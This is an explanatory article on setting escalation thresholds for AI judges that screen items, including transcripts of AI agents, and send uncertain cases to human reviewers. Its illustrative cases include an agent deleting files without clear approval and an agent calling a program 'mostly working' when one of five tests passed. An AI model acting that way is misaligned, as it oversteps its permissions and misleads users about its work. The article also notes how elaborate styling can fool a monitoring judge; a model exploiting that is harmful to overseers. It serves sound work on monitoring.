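# Setting escalation thresholds when automated judges hand uncertain cases to humans

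## What an escalation threshold decides

An automated judge is a model, today usually a language model, that grades, compares or screens items and gives a confidence score with each verdict. The items may be chatbot answers, social media posts, card payments or the logs of other AI systems. Organisations often accept the judge's verdict when its confidence is high and send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. An escalation threshold is the confidence score below which a case goes to the reviewer.

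Automated judges are useful because they can handle many cases quickly and at low cost. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial judge called JEV, which returns only a verdict and a probability for each possible label. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts and has a median response time of 0.15 seconds. Some cases are still worth escalating because the verdicts vary in reliability, and the probabilities partly show which ones are unreliable. On 4,850 benchmark items with two possible answers each, JEV was right on 55% of those where its confidence was below 0.6, little better than a coin toss, and on 98% of those where its confidence was 1.

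In a cascade, each automated judge passes its uncertain cases to a stronger or more expensive one. Li and colleagues pass them to GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model that costs about 12 dollars per 1,000 verdicts. With a cut-off at 0.9, JEV would pass on 1,106 of the 4,850 items. GPT-6 was right on 75% of those, against 68% for JEV. Some of the benchmark's labels are wrong, so the true figures are probably a little better, but these items are clearly hard for the stronger model too. Cases that are still uncertain at the end of the cascade must either go to a person or be decided by a guess that nobody checks.

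Cases also go to people for reasons unrelated to the judge's confidence. Meta is moving much of the moderation on Facebook and Instagram to language models. According to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, these models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and the company planned to have AI handle nine in ten tasks for some content types by the end of 2026. Meta still reserves certain decisions for people, including the final appeal when it disables an account, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. Those decisions go to people because of what is at stake, so a threshold on the judge's score applies only to the remaining cases.

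### Pass, review, block

Suppose the judge's score is the probability that an item breaks a rule. The system passes items that score below a lower boundary, blocks those that score above an upper boundary, and sends those in between, the gray zone, to a reviewer. The two boundaries can move independently. Lowering the lower one gives reviewers more items that look harmless, and raising the upper one gives them more that look like violations.

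The payment company Stripe sells a fraud filter, Radar, that scores each payment's risk from 0 to 100. By default, a score of 65 or more counts as "elevated" risk and 75 or more as "highest", according to Stripe's *Supported attributes*. A default rule blocks payments at the highest level, although Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* now recommends replacing that fixed cut-off with controls that adjust their own thresholds. Payments at the elevated level go through by default, and on some plans the merchant can review them in a queue, as Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains.

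An elevated payment goes through whether or not anyone has looked at it, so until a reviewer acts, it is treated the same as a payment that passed. Content moderation has the same problem. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes a typical lag between when a service refers a post to its moderators and when they see it, because staff are limited and the number of referrals fluctuates. Whoever sets the boundaries therefore also has to decide what happens to an item while it waits.

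### A running example

This example and its figures are fictional. A company runs AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Each task leaves a transcript of what the agent did. An automated judge screens 10,000 transcripts a day for violations of the company's rules, and 200 of them contain real violations. The judge's scores fall into six groups.

| Judge's score | Transcripts per day | Real violations | Harmless transcripts |
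|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 8,500 | 17 | 8,483 |
| 0.02 | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |

A miss (a violation that passes) costs the company 500, a false alarm (a harmless transcript that the system blocks) costs 50, and a review costs 5. The unit could be dollars or anything else, because only the ratios affect where the boundaries belong. We assume for now that reviewers are always right.

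As an illustration, suppose the lower boundary is 0.05 and the upper one is 0.70. The groups at 0.002 and 0.02 pass, the group at 0.80 is blocked, and reviewers take the three groups in between.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of items that truly are violations | 200 of 10,000, or 2% |
| Calibration | Match between stated probability and observed frequency | Of the 150 transcripts at 0.30, 45 are violations, which is 30% |
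| Escalation rate | Share of all items that go to reviewers | 550 of 10,000, or 5.5% |
| Coverage | Share of all items that the judge decides alone | 9,450 of 10,000, or 94.5% |
| Misses | Violations that pass | 17 + 18 = 35 a day |
| False alarms | Harmless items that the system blocks | 10 a day |
| Residual error | Error rate among the items the judge decides alone | 45 of 9,450, or about 0.5% |

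Calibration is perfect here by construction, which no real judge achieves.

Research papers use other names for some of these quantities. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of content moderation, calls the escalation rate the "escalation ratio". The ratio ranged from 16% to 26% across seven language models on a text benchmark, far above the 5.5% in the example, but the researchers had built a test set in which the model was wrong on about one item in six. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calls residual error the "false discovery rate", which can be confusing because statisticians normally use that phrase for the share of alarms that are false. In the example, that share is 10 out of 50, or 20%, while the residual error is 0.5%.

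Residual error can be misleading when prevalence is low. A judge that passed every transcript without reading it would have an error rate of only 2%. The half percent above includes 35 misses, which means more than one in six of the day's real violations get through. Reports of residual error for a screening system should therefore also give misses as a share of all violations. At the stated prices, those 35 misses cost 17,500 a day, while all the reviews cost 2,750, which strongly suggests that the illustrative gray zone is too narrow.

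### When a single cut-off is enough

Much of the research on AI judges uses one threshold instead of the two in the scheme above. The system accepts the verdict if the judge's confidence is high enough and escalates the item otherwise. Li and colleagues use this design, as do Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) in *Trust or Escalate*. If *p* is the probability that an item is a violation, the judge's verdict is the likelier label, and its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. A confidence threshold of 0.8 then passes items with *p* below 0.2, blocks those with *p* above 0.8 and escalates the rest. A single confidence threshold is therefore equivalent to two boundaries on *p* at equal distances from 0.5.

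The condition under which that symmetry is right goes back to C. K. Chow, who published the optimal rule in 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, restate it in modern form. Let every error cost 1, whichever way it goes, and let a review cost *c*. Passing an item costs *p* on average, because that is how often it turns out to be a violation. Blocking it costs 1 − *p*. A review costs *c* in any case. So passing is cheapest when *p* < *c*, blocking is cheapest when *p* > 1 − *c*, and a reviewer should get the item when

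*c* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *c*.

This is the same as escalating whenever the confidence is 1 − *c* or less. With *c* = 0.2, the gray zone runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If *c* exceeds 0.5, there is no gray zone, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time and a guess therefore costs less than a review.

The derivation works only because it assumes both errors carry the same loss, which they don't in the running example. The judge is 0.90 confident about both a transcript scored 0.10 and one scored 0.90, so a single confidence cut-off must treat them alike. But passing the first carries an expected loss of 0.10 × 500 = 50, while blocking the second carries an expected loss of 0.10 × 50 = 5. No cut-off on confidence alone can reflect that tenfold difference. When the losses differ, each boundary must be set separately, based on the cost of a review relative to the loss from the error it would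 prevent. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes one way to find the two boundaries, by minimising total cost over a classifier's observed trade-off between hits and false alarms. It also points out that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

A single cut-off is reasonable for much of the work on AI judges. Jung and colleagues, for example, study judges that pick the better of two responses, where wrongly preferring A is no worse than wrongly preferring B. In screening, the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. Bachar and colleagues set their cut-off by weighing an undetected error against a human review, but they give every error the same weight, whether the model left up a violent video or took down a harmless one. They acknowledge that real errors vary in severity. A platform that considers one of these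 mistakes much worse than the other would need two cut-offs.

### Three reasons for a doubtful score

A threshold determines which items the judge escalates, but what should happen to them next depends on why their scores were middling. Three transcripts from the running example, all scored 0.50, illustrate this.

A case can be uncertain for different reasons. Evidence may be missing, as when an agent deletes a folder and the log begins too late to show whether the user had agreed to it. The rule may be unclear, as when a complete log shows that the user gave a general permission to delete files a week earlier, but the company's rule on "unapproved deletion" doesn't specify whether old permissions count. Competent people may also disagree about how to judge a case. For example, an agent told its user that a program was "mostly working" when four of its five tests had passed. The rule forbids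 misleading the user, but experienced reviewers who have read the whole log still disagree about whether the phrase was misleading.

When a judge is uncertain because it lacks evidence, a machine can often find that evidence. Badshah and colleagues had small language models judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. When a judge was too uncertain, the system ran a web search and asked again, and it set the item aside for human review only if the judge was still too uncertain. In one setting, with a tolerated error rate of 20%, coverage rose from 7% to 82%. Across all settings at that tolerance, coverage rose by 13 to 97 percentage points, though 20% is a generous tolerance for most purposes. The search results made the judge less certain on about 14 to 29% of items. Badshah and colleagues did not run the human review, so the study shows how many items need not reach a person,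 but not what a person would do with the rest. The results still support searching for evidence before sending an item to a reviewer.

More evidence doesn't help when the rule is unclear. A reviewer can decide the deletion case, but the next reviewer may decide an identical case differently, and the judge will keep escalating such cases until someone amends the rule. Bachar and colleagues built this distinction into their judge's output, which can be "yes", "no", a code for inconclusive evidence or a code for an inconclusive definition. Items with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, while those with an inconclusive definition prompt a change to the guidelines or new training data for the model.

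Cases on which people really disagree are harder to handle because it is unclear what would count as an error. Jung and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it matches the majority of human annotators, which is workable but gives the minority no weight. They found that GPT-4, the strongest judge in their tests, overestimated how often the majority would agree with it. With a better confidence measure, the cases their system declined to judge were largely ones that people also regarded as subjective. Sending such a case to one reviewer yields only one opinion, so these cases need a procedure for settling differences, such as a discussion, a vote, or an arbitration step like the one mammography screening uses when two readers disagree.

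Applying the wrong remedy wastes money and can increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked groups of people to rate the toxicity of online comments and the similarity of word pairs, and measured each person's own uncertainty separately from the disagreement within the group. For the tenth of items with the most individual uncertainty, added context reduced that uncertainty by 26% on the comments and 21% on the word pairs. For the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines written after a group discussion reduced the disagreement by 11% and 22%. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 3.5% on the comments and 2.1% on the word pairs. Their measure of disagreement also doesn't separate unclear instructions from differences of outlook, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better rule and how much from people changing their minds.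 The effects are also modest. In a simulation that matched each remedy to its cause, the average improvement was no longer statistically significant once they included the items that had needed no remedy.

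## Testing whether the judge's confidence finds its errors

A confidence threshold can work only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Otherwise, the cases sent to reviewers are no more likely to contain errors than the ones the judge decides alone.

The usual measure of how well a judge's confidence finds its errors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. At 0.5, sending the least confident cases to a reviewer finds no more errors than sending random cases. At 1, every wrong verdict has lower confidence than every right one.

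### Where the confidence score comes from

Several signals can serve as a language model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that they are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on another.

The most direct signal is the label probability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so when it answers "A" or "B", its operator can read the probability of each answer. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this signal on four open models that compared pairs of chatbot answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across three benchmarks, which is useful but far from perfect. But the large vendors increasingly withhold these probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never offered them,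 Google withdrew them from Gemini starting with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

The alternative is to ask the judge how confident it is. The standard advice used to be against this, because models overstated their confidence and favoured a few round numbers. *SCOPE* supports that advice for the 2024 models it tested. Their stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, which is no better than chance. Newer models can do much better. When Li and colleagues had GPT-6 state a probability for each label, those probabilities had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91 on three benchmarks.

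Hsiao also found that on tasks where human raters disagree more, stated confidence held up better than label probabilities for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the reverse was true for the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Hsiao also tested a prompt that told judges they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue for both answers before deciding. On five newer models, it cut the average calibration error from about 11% to 8% and slightly improved accuracy. On five older models, it also improved calibration but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Hsiao didn't measure error ranking, so it's unclear whether the prompt would make a threshold better at finding errors.

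A third possibility is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in every setting, but only at 0.20 to 0.59. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong less often when it did. These are older models answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge with a consistent bias will also give the same wrong answer every time. Simulated Annotators, the confidence measure that Jung and colleagues use, varies the examples in the prompt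 to try to get more informative disagreement.

Judges that compare two answers can also be tested by reversing the order of the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. Reversal changed JEV's verdict on 3.7% of the pairs in one of Li and colleagues' benchmarks and 11.1% in another. A threshold escalates these verdicts if the judge's confidence in them falls below it. Only 3 of JEV's 95 changed verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a threshold at 0.9 would have escalated nearly all of them. For Gemini 3 Flash, 98 of 152 changed verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

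Averaging the probabilities from both orders is therefore most useful for judges that are confident and unstable. It raised the AUROC of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.82 to 0.91 but left JEV's almost unchanged at 0.86. When a judge screens single transcripts, there is no order to reverse, but its operator can reword the rule instead. Rewording changed JEV's verdict on 4 of 48 examples, while repeating the identical request 96 times changed none.

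### Drawing residual error against coverage

The AUROC is a single number, so a curve is better for seeing what a threshold would achieve. To draw the curve, the evaluator sorts the judge's verdicts on a labelled sample from most to least confident and goes down the list, plotting the share of verdicts included so far (the coverage) against the share of those that are wrong (the residual error). If the confidence signal is good, the curve stays low for most of its length and rises towards the end, where the doubtful cases are. A useless signal gives a roughly flat line at the judge's overall error rate.

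Here is the curve for the running example, where the judge's confidence is the probability of the more likely label. The last column shows the best possible curve for a judge with the same number of errors.

| Accept verdicts with confidence of at least | Coverage | Wrong verdicts accepted | Residual error | Residual error with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 85% | 17 | 0.20% | 0% |
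| 0.98 | 94% | 35 | 0.37% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 65 | 0.67% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 97.5% | 75 | 0.77% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 99% | 120 | 1.21% | 0.71% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 170 | 1.70% | 1.70% |

The formula for the last column comes from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025). Perfect ranking puts all of a judge's errors at the end of the list. If the judge's overall accuracy is *a*, residual error is then zero up to a coverage of *a*, and 1 − *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*.

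Real judges cannot reach that curve. The example's judge has an AUROC of about 0.92 and perfect calibration but still falls short, because half of the transcripts it scores at 0.50 are violations and the score doesn't distinguish them from the other half. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to causes including inherently unpredictable labels, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, small samples and data that differ from the training data. A better confidence signal helps with only some of these.

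For a screening judge, a second curve should show misses as a share of all violations. At 97% coverage the residual error rate is only 0.67%, but all 65 errors are misses, and they make up nearly a third of the day's violations.

### Calibration is a separate property

Good calibration does not guarantee good error ranking. Suppose the judge in the example gave every transcript a score of 0.02. It would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% of transcripts are violations, but no threshold could separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. If it instead kept its original verdicts and squeezed its confidence scores into the range from 0.9 to 1 without changing their order, it would be badly overconfident, but the curve above would have the same shape.

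This also happens with real judges. *SCOPE* tests Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, as a judge on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired chatbot answers. Calibration error here is the average gap between the judge's confidence and its accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence.

| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.092 | 0.752 |
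| Stated confidence | 0.059 | 0.485 |
| Agreement when the order is reversed | 0.082 | 0.726 |
| Label probability averaged over both orders | 0.062 | 0.761 |

Of the four signals, stated confidence was the best calibrated but the only one that couldn't be used to find errors. Choosing a signal by calibration error alone would therefore have meant using one that is useless for deciding which cases to escalate.

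Recalibrating the scores rarely improves the ranking. Most methods stretch or compress the scale but keep the order, so at any given coverage the judge accepts the same items and makes the same errors, as Rabanser and Papernot point out. Temperature scaling, the most common method, never changes the order when there are two labels. In their image-recognition experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely moved the curve, whereas averaging five separately trained models improved both.

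Recalibrating on a small sample can make calibration worse. Li and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to JEV on 32 to 64 labelled items per benchmark. On new items, the probabilities improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other two.

Calibration still matters when computing the boundaries from costs, as Chow's rule does, because the calculation treats a score of 0.10 as a 10% chance of a violation. If the judge ranks cases well but is poorly calibrated, a team can still use labelled data to set the threshold. Poor ranking is more serious because no threshold can make up for it.

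### A cheap judge with GPT-6 behind it

Li and colleagues tested whether JEV's confidence is good enough to decide which cases need a stronger judge. The stronger judge was GPT-6 and no person took part, so the study is evidence about whether confidence finds errors, not about how well human reviewers handle the cases they receive.

JEV's accuracy rose with its confidence, from 55.1% when confidence was below 0.6 to 97.8% when it was 1. GPT-6 also did worse on the items JEV was unsure about, but its advantage over JEV was concentrated there. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, the two were almost equally accurate, at 94.7% for JEV and 94.4% for GPT-6.

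The results varied a lot between benchmarks, though. For each one, the table shows how well JEV's confidence ranked its errors and what share of items it had to escalate to keep the combined accuracy within half a point of GPT-6's.

| Benchmark | The judge's task | AUROC | Escalation rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two chatbot answers | 0.88 | 0% |
| HaluEval | Decide whether the evidence supports an answer | 0.83 | 11% |
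| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding tasks | 0.73 | 90% |

These differences come from JEV's accuracy and how well its confidence identifies its errors. On RewardBench, JEV was as accurate as GPT-6, so it could have decided every case. On JudgeBench, it was 12 points less accurate, and its confidence was also a poorer guide to its errors. A threshold copied from one kind of work to another could therefore be wasteful or unsafe.

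Style can also mislead the judge without lowering its confidence. On RM-Bench, where the researchers could vary how elaborately each answer was written, the AUROC was 0.839 when both answers had the same style and 0.764 when the worse answer was more elaborate. Among verdicts with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, JEV was wrong on 17% of these misleading pairs, compared with 5% of same-style pairs. A stricter threshold could make up for this, but only by escalating about three quarters of the misleading pairs.

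Confidence didn't help find errors when the judges checked general prose without a reference text. They had to say whether each of 200 responses contained made-up claims. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, so no threshold would have helped. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96, so escalating to a stronger model wouldn't have solved the problem either.

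The escalation rates in the table come from trying many thresholds on the same items used to score them, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new items. Li and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 new pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. JEV escalated 31.5% of the new pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs it had judged wrongly. The combined system was 93.4% accurate, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It could beat GPT-6 alone because JEV was right on some of the pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

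Most of those pairs came from RewardBench, where JEV is strong. On the JudgeBench part, the cascade escalated 65% of pairs and scored 92.2%, slightly below GPT-6's 93.0%. The same procedure failed once, when GPT-5.6 was the fallback. It chose a threshold of 0.7 and lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs.

The researchers ran a final live test on two new sets of tasks on which JEV was weak. They set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 using a more cautious rule and 100 labelled pairs from each set. On the remaining 570 pairs, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs and scored 90.2%, the same as GPT-6, but cost only a quarter less. This is reassuring, because a weak judge with a suitable threshold saves less money but doesn't reduce accuracy. It would be less reassuring if people were the fallback, because few organisations can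 have staff review three quarters of all cases.

Even when a judge's confidence ranks its errors well, the mistakes it shares with a second judge remain. GPT-6 also gave the wrong answer on 15 of the 75 JudgeBench items that JEV got wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three other models repeated 82 of JEV's 84 confident errors.

### Uncertainty that more labels can reduce

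Researchers call a judge's uncertainty epistemic, or reducible, when more information would reduce it. Uncertainty that comes from disagreement among experts is aleatoric, or irreducible, because asking more experts only confirms that they disagree.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) proposes a way to separate expected disagreement among experts from uncertainty about what the experts think. The method estimates how a whole pool of experts would label an item. It starts with the judge's prediction, which it counts as a certain number of expert labels, and adds any existing expert labels. The total uncertainty is the sum of the disagreement expected within the pool and the remaining doubt about the pool's views.

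A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the best estimate for two items is that experts would split evenly between "violation" and "harmless". Nobody has labelled item A, while ten experts have labelled item B and split five to five. A score based on total uncertainty treats the two alike. In Lail's model, one more label reduces the expected squared error of the estimate by

(1 − the sum of the squared label shares) / (*t* + *n* + 1)²,

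where *t* is the number of labels the judge's prediction is worth and *n* is the number of real labels. With *t* = 5, this is 0.5/36 for item A and 0.5/256 for item B. The next label is worth about seven times as much on item A.

Lail first tested a judge based on GPT-5.6 on a task with known answers. The judge read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice, predicted how often each face would come up, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its average confidence was 90.9 when the description contained no information and 14.8 when the description was nearly exact. Escalating the low-confidence cases was no better than choosing cases at random. The result shows that a plausible-looking confidence score can be badly misleading, though it isn't clear how the model interpreted "confidence", and predicting dice is very different from judging transcripts.

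The second test used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Each method selected a tenth of the pairs for extra labels, and Lail measured how much error those labels removed.

| How the method chose items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest reducible uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

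Reducible uncertainty did 83% better than total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest labels did almost as well. Lail's planned main comparison used a related score and was inconclusive. The benefit also came from differences in how many labels each item already had. New transcripts usually have none, so the method would have to detect which ones are unfamiliar to the judge, and the sentence pairs varied too little to test that. For now, separating reducible from total uncertainty is more useful for deciding which items to label than for setting a threshold on live cases, where a disputed transcript needs a decision even if another opinion won't settle the dispute.

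### Checks before setting a threshold

These checks need a labelled sample from the work the judge will actually do.

1. Find out how well people agree with each other, and hold the judge to the same measure. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had three experts score each of 1,994 answers. The experts' average agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect. Correlation with human scores is not enough, because a judge that is always too harsh can still correlate well. Of 54 models, 36 passed a correlation test, but only 27 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

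2. Recheck the labels behind apparent errors, especially the confident ones. When a member of Li and colleagues' team rechecked 26 HaluEval answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had supposedly got wrong, the evidence contradicted or failed to support the original label in 24 cases.

3. Fix the model version, the prompt and the output format before measuring anything. JEV's probabilities shifted by 0.055 on average when the same question changed from a choice between two labels to a yes-or-no question. That is enough to move many cases across a boundary.

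4. Draw the curve separately for each important type of item. In the live test, JEV's AUROC was only 0.57 on tasks about following formatting instructions, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 on the other tasks in the same set. An average would have hidden this.

5. Compare the threshold with random escalation at the same cost. Across Li and colleagues' three main benchmarks, a threshold of 0.9 gave an accuracy of 90.2%, while random escalation gave 89.0%.

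6. Test cases designed to mislead the judge, such as a violation that the agent explains at length in a careful, professional tone. Ordinary samples may contain too few of these to reveal confident errors.

If the judge's low-confidence cases contain errors no more often than randomly chosen cases, moving the threshold won't help. The operator needs a different confidence signal or a different judge, and people have to make the decisions until one passes this test.

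## Pricing errors and reviews to find the two boundaries

If the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong, the next step is to decide how much doubt justifies a review. A case should go to a reviewer when a review costs less on average than either passing or blocking the item. Chow's rule makes this comparison assuming that all errors cost the same and the reviewer is never wrong. The version below drops both assumptions.

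### Deriving the boundaries

Let *p* be the probability that an item is a violation, and let *M*, *F* and *R* be the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a review. Reviewers miss a share *b* of the violations they see and wrongly block a share *a* of the harmless items. Correct decisions cost nothing. The three options then have these expected costs:

- Passing costs *pM*.
- Blocking costs (1 − *p*)*F*.
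- Reviewing costs *R* + *pbM* + (1 − *p*)*aF*.

At the lower boundary, passing and reviewing cost the same. Setting the first and third expressions equal and solving for *p* gives

lower = (*R* + *aF*) / ((1 − *b*)*M* + *aF*).

At the upper boundary, blocking and reviewing cost the same, which gives

upper = ((1 − *a*)*F* − *R*) / ((1 − *a*)*F* + *bM*).

In the running example, *M* is 500, *F* is 50 and *R* is 5. With perfect reviewers, *a* and *b* are zero, so the lower boundary is 5/500 = 0.01 and the upper boundary is 45/50 = 0.90. Reviewers get every group except the lowest, which comes to 1,500 transcripts a day. Misses and reviews together cost 16,000 a day, compared with 20,750 for the illustrative gray zone from 0.05 to 0.70.

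Now suppose that reviewers miss 20% of violations and wrongly block 5% of harmless transcripts. These rates are invented, and a later section covers measured ones. The boundaries become 0.019 and 0.288, and reviewers get 1,200 transcripts. The table shows each option's expected cost per transcript.

| Judge's score | Pass | Block | Review by a perfect reviewer | Review by an imperfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
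| 0.002 | 1 | 49.90 | 5 | 7.70 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 49 | 5 | 9.45 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 17.25 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 35 | 5 | 36.75 |
| 0.50 | 250 | 25 | 5 | 56.25 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 10 | 5 | 85.50 |

The lower boundary barely moves, but the upper one falls from 0.90 to 0.288. Blocking a violation costs nothing, whereas sending it to these reviewers costs 100 on average, twice the cost of a false alarm, because they miss one in five at 500 each. Among transcripts that are fairly likely to be violations, the reviewers' misses therefore cost more than the false alarms they prevent. Even if reviewers missed only 5% of violations, the upper boundary would still fall to 0.59.

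A company that used these imperfect reviewers but kept the boundaries meant for perfect ones would pay about 37,600 a day instead of 30,400. It would pay only slightly more, 39,250, with no reviewers and the best single cut-off between passing and blocking.

With the new upper boundary, the system blocks the whole group at 0.30, even though 105 of its 150 transcripts are harmless. This is right only if 50 covers the full cost of a false alarm, including handling complaints. If a false alarm cost 75, the upper boundary would be 0.39 and the group would go back to the reviewers.

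### Where a review is worth most

It may seem natural to send reviewers the cases closest to 0.5, where the judge is least sure. But a review is worth the most where passing and blocking are equally bad. Without reviewers, passing is cheaper than blocking when *pM* is less than (1 − *p*)*F*, so the cut-off between them is

*F* / (*F* + *M*) = 50/550 = 0.091.

At that score, either choice has an expected cost of about 45, so a perfect review that costs 5 saves about 40. At a score of 0.50, blocking the item has an expected cost of 25, so the same review saves 20.

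As reviews become more expensive or less accurate, the gray zone shrinks towards 0.091 from both sides. It disappears when *R* reaches

(1 − *a* − *b*) × *MF* / (*M* + *F*).

In the example, a review is worth buying at any price below about 45 if the reviewers are perfect, but only below about 34 with the imperfect ones. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the reviewers' verdicts are no better than chance, and even a free review is worthless. This could happen when a rule is so unclear that reviewers are effectively guessing.

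Savings also vary widely within the gray zone. With the imperfect reviewers, each review saves 27.75 at 0.10 but only 0.55 at 0.02. The 900 transcripts at 0.02 make up three quarters of the workload but provide about 6% of the savings, so their reviews are the obvious ones to drop if there aren't enough staff.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking language model answers for review by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, how much harm they could do and what the review costs. On its benchmark, though, this ranking nearly tied with a plain ranking by risk on the main measure when reviewers could check 20% of the answers.

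### Simpler versions of the formula

If both errors cost the same amount *L* and reviewers make both kinds of mistake at the same rate *r*, the two boundaries are again equally far from 0.5. The system should then escalate whenever the judge's confidence is below

1 − *r* − *R*/*L*.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives this rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives the same threshold for an AI agent that can hand its task to a more reliable one. If the reviewer is perfect, *r* is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule, which *Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses. Even work with two boundaries often assumes perfect reviewers, as *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does. As the example shows, that assumption can put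 the upper boundary far too high.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a cost-based rule on river data. For each day, their model predicted whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With perfect reviewers and these costs, the rule escalates a day that the model calls safe if the chance of error is above 1%, but a day that it calls warm only if the chance is above 33%.

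The reviewers were simulated and erred at a fixed rate. The model alone was right on 92.7% of days. Adding reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered that to 91.3%, while reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. Reviewers broke even at about 93% accuracy, which was the model's own accuracy on the days it escalated.

With perfect reviewers, the system cost 0.567 a day, compared with 0.596 for a fully automatic system whose cut-off suited the prices, so the reviewers added very little. With reviewers who were right 70% of the time, the cost rose to 1.563, even though the rule accounted for their mistakes. One likely reason is that the system could only accept the model's verdict or ask for a review. It couldn't treat a day as warm when the model rated it as probably safe, although doing so often costs least when misses are expensive.

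The study also shows that a very low boundary is hard to apply. The researchers trained a separate model to estimate the chance of error. It ranked errors slightly better than the original model's confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but applying Chow's rule to the original confidence cost less, at 0.416 a day. The separate model had only 1,195 days of training data, too few to estimate risks near 1% well.

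### Where these rules come from

Engineers and doctors worked out these rules long before AI judges existed. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how the error rate of a pattern-recognition system falls as the system rejects, or declines to classify, more inputs. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had already derived the best rule in 1957, both for a fixed penalty per rejection and for a cap on the share of inputs rejected.

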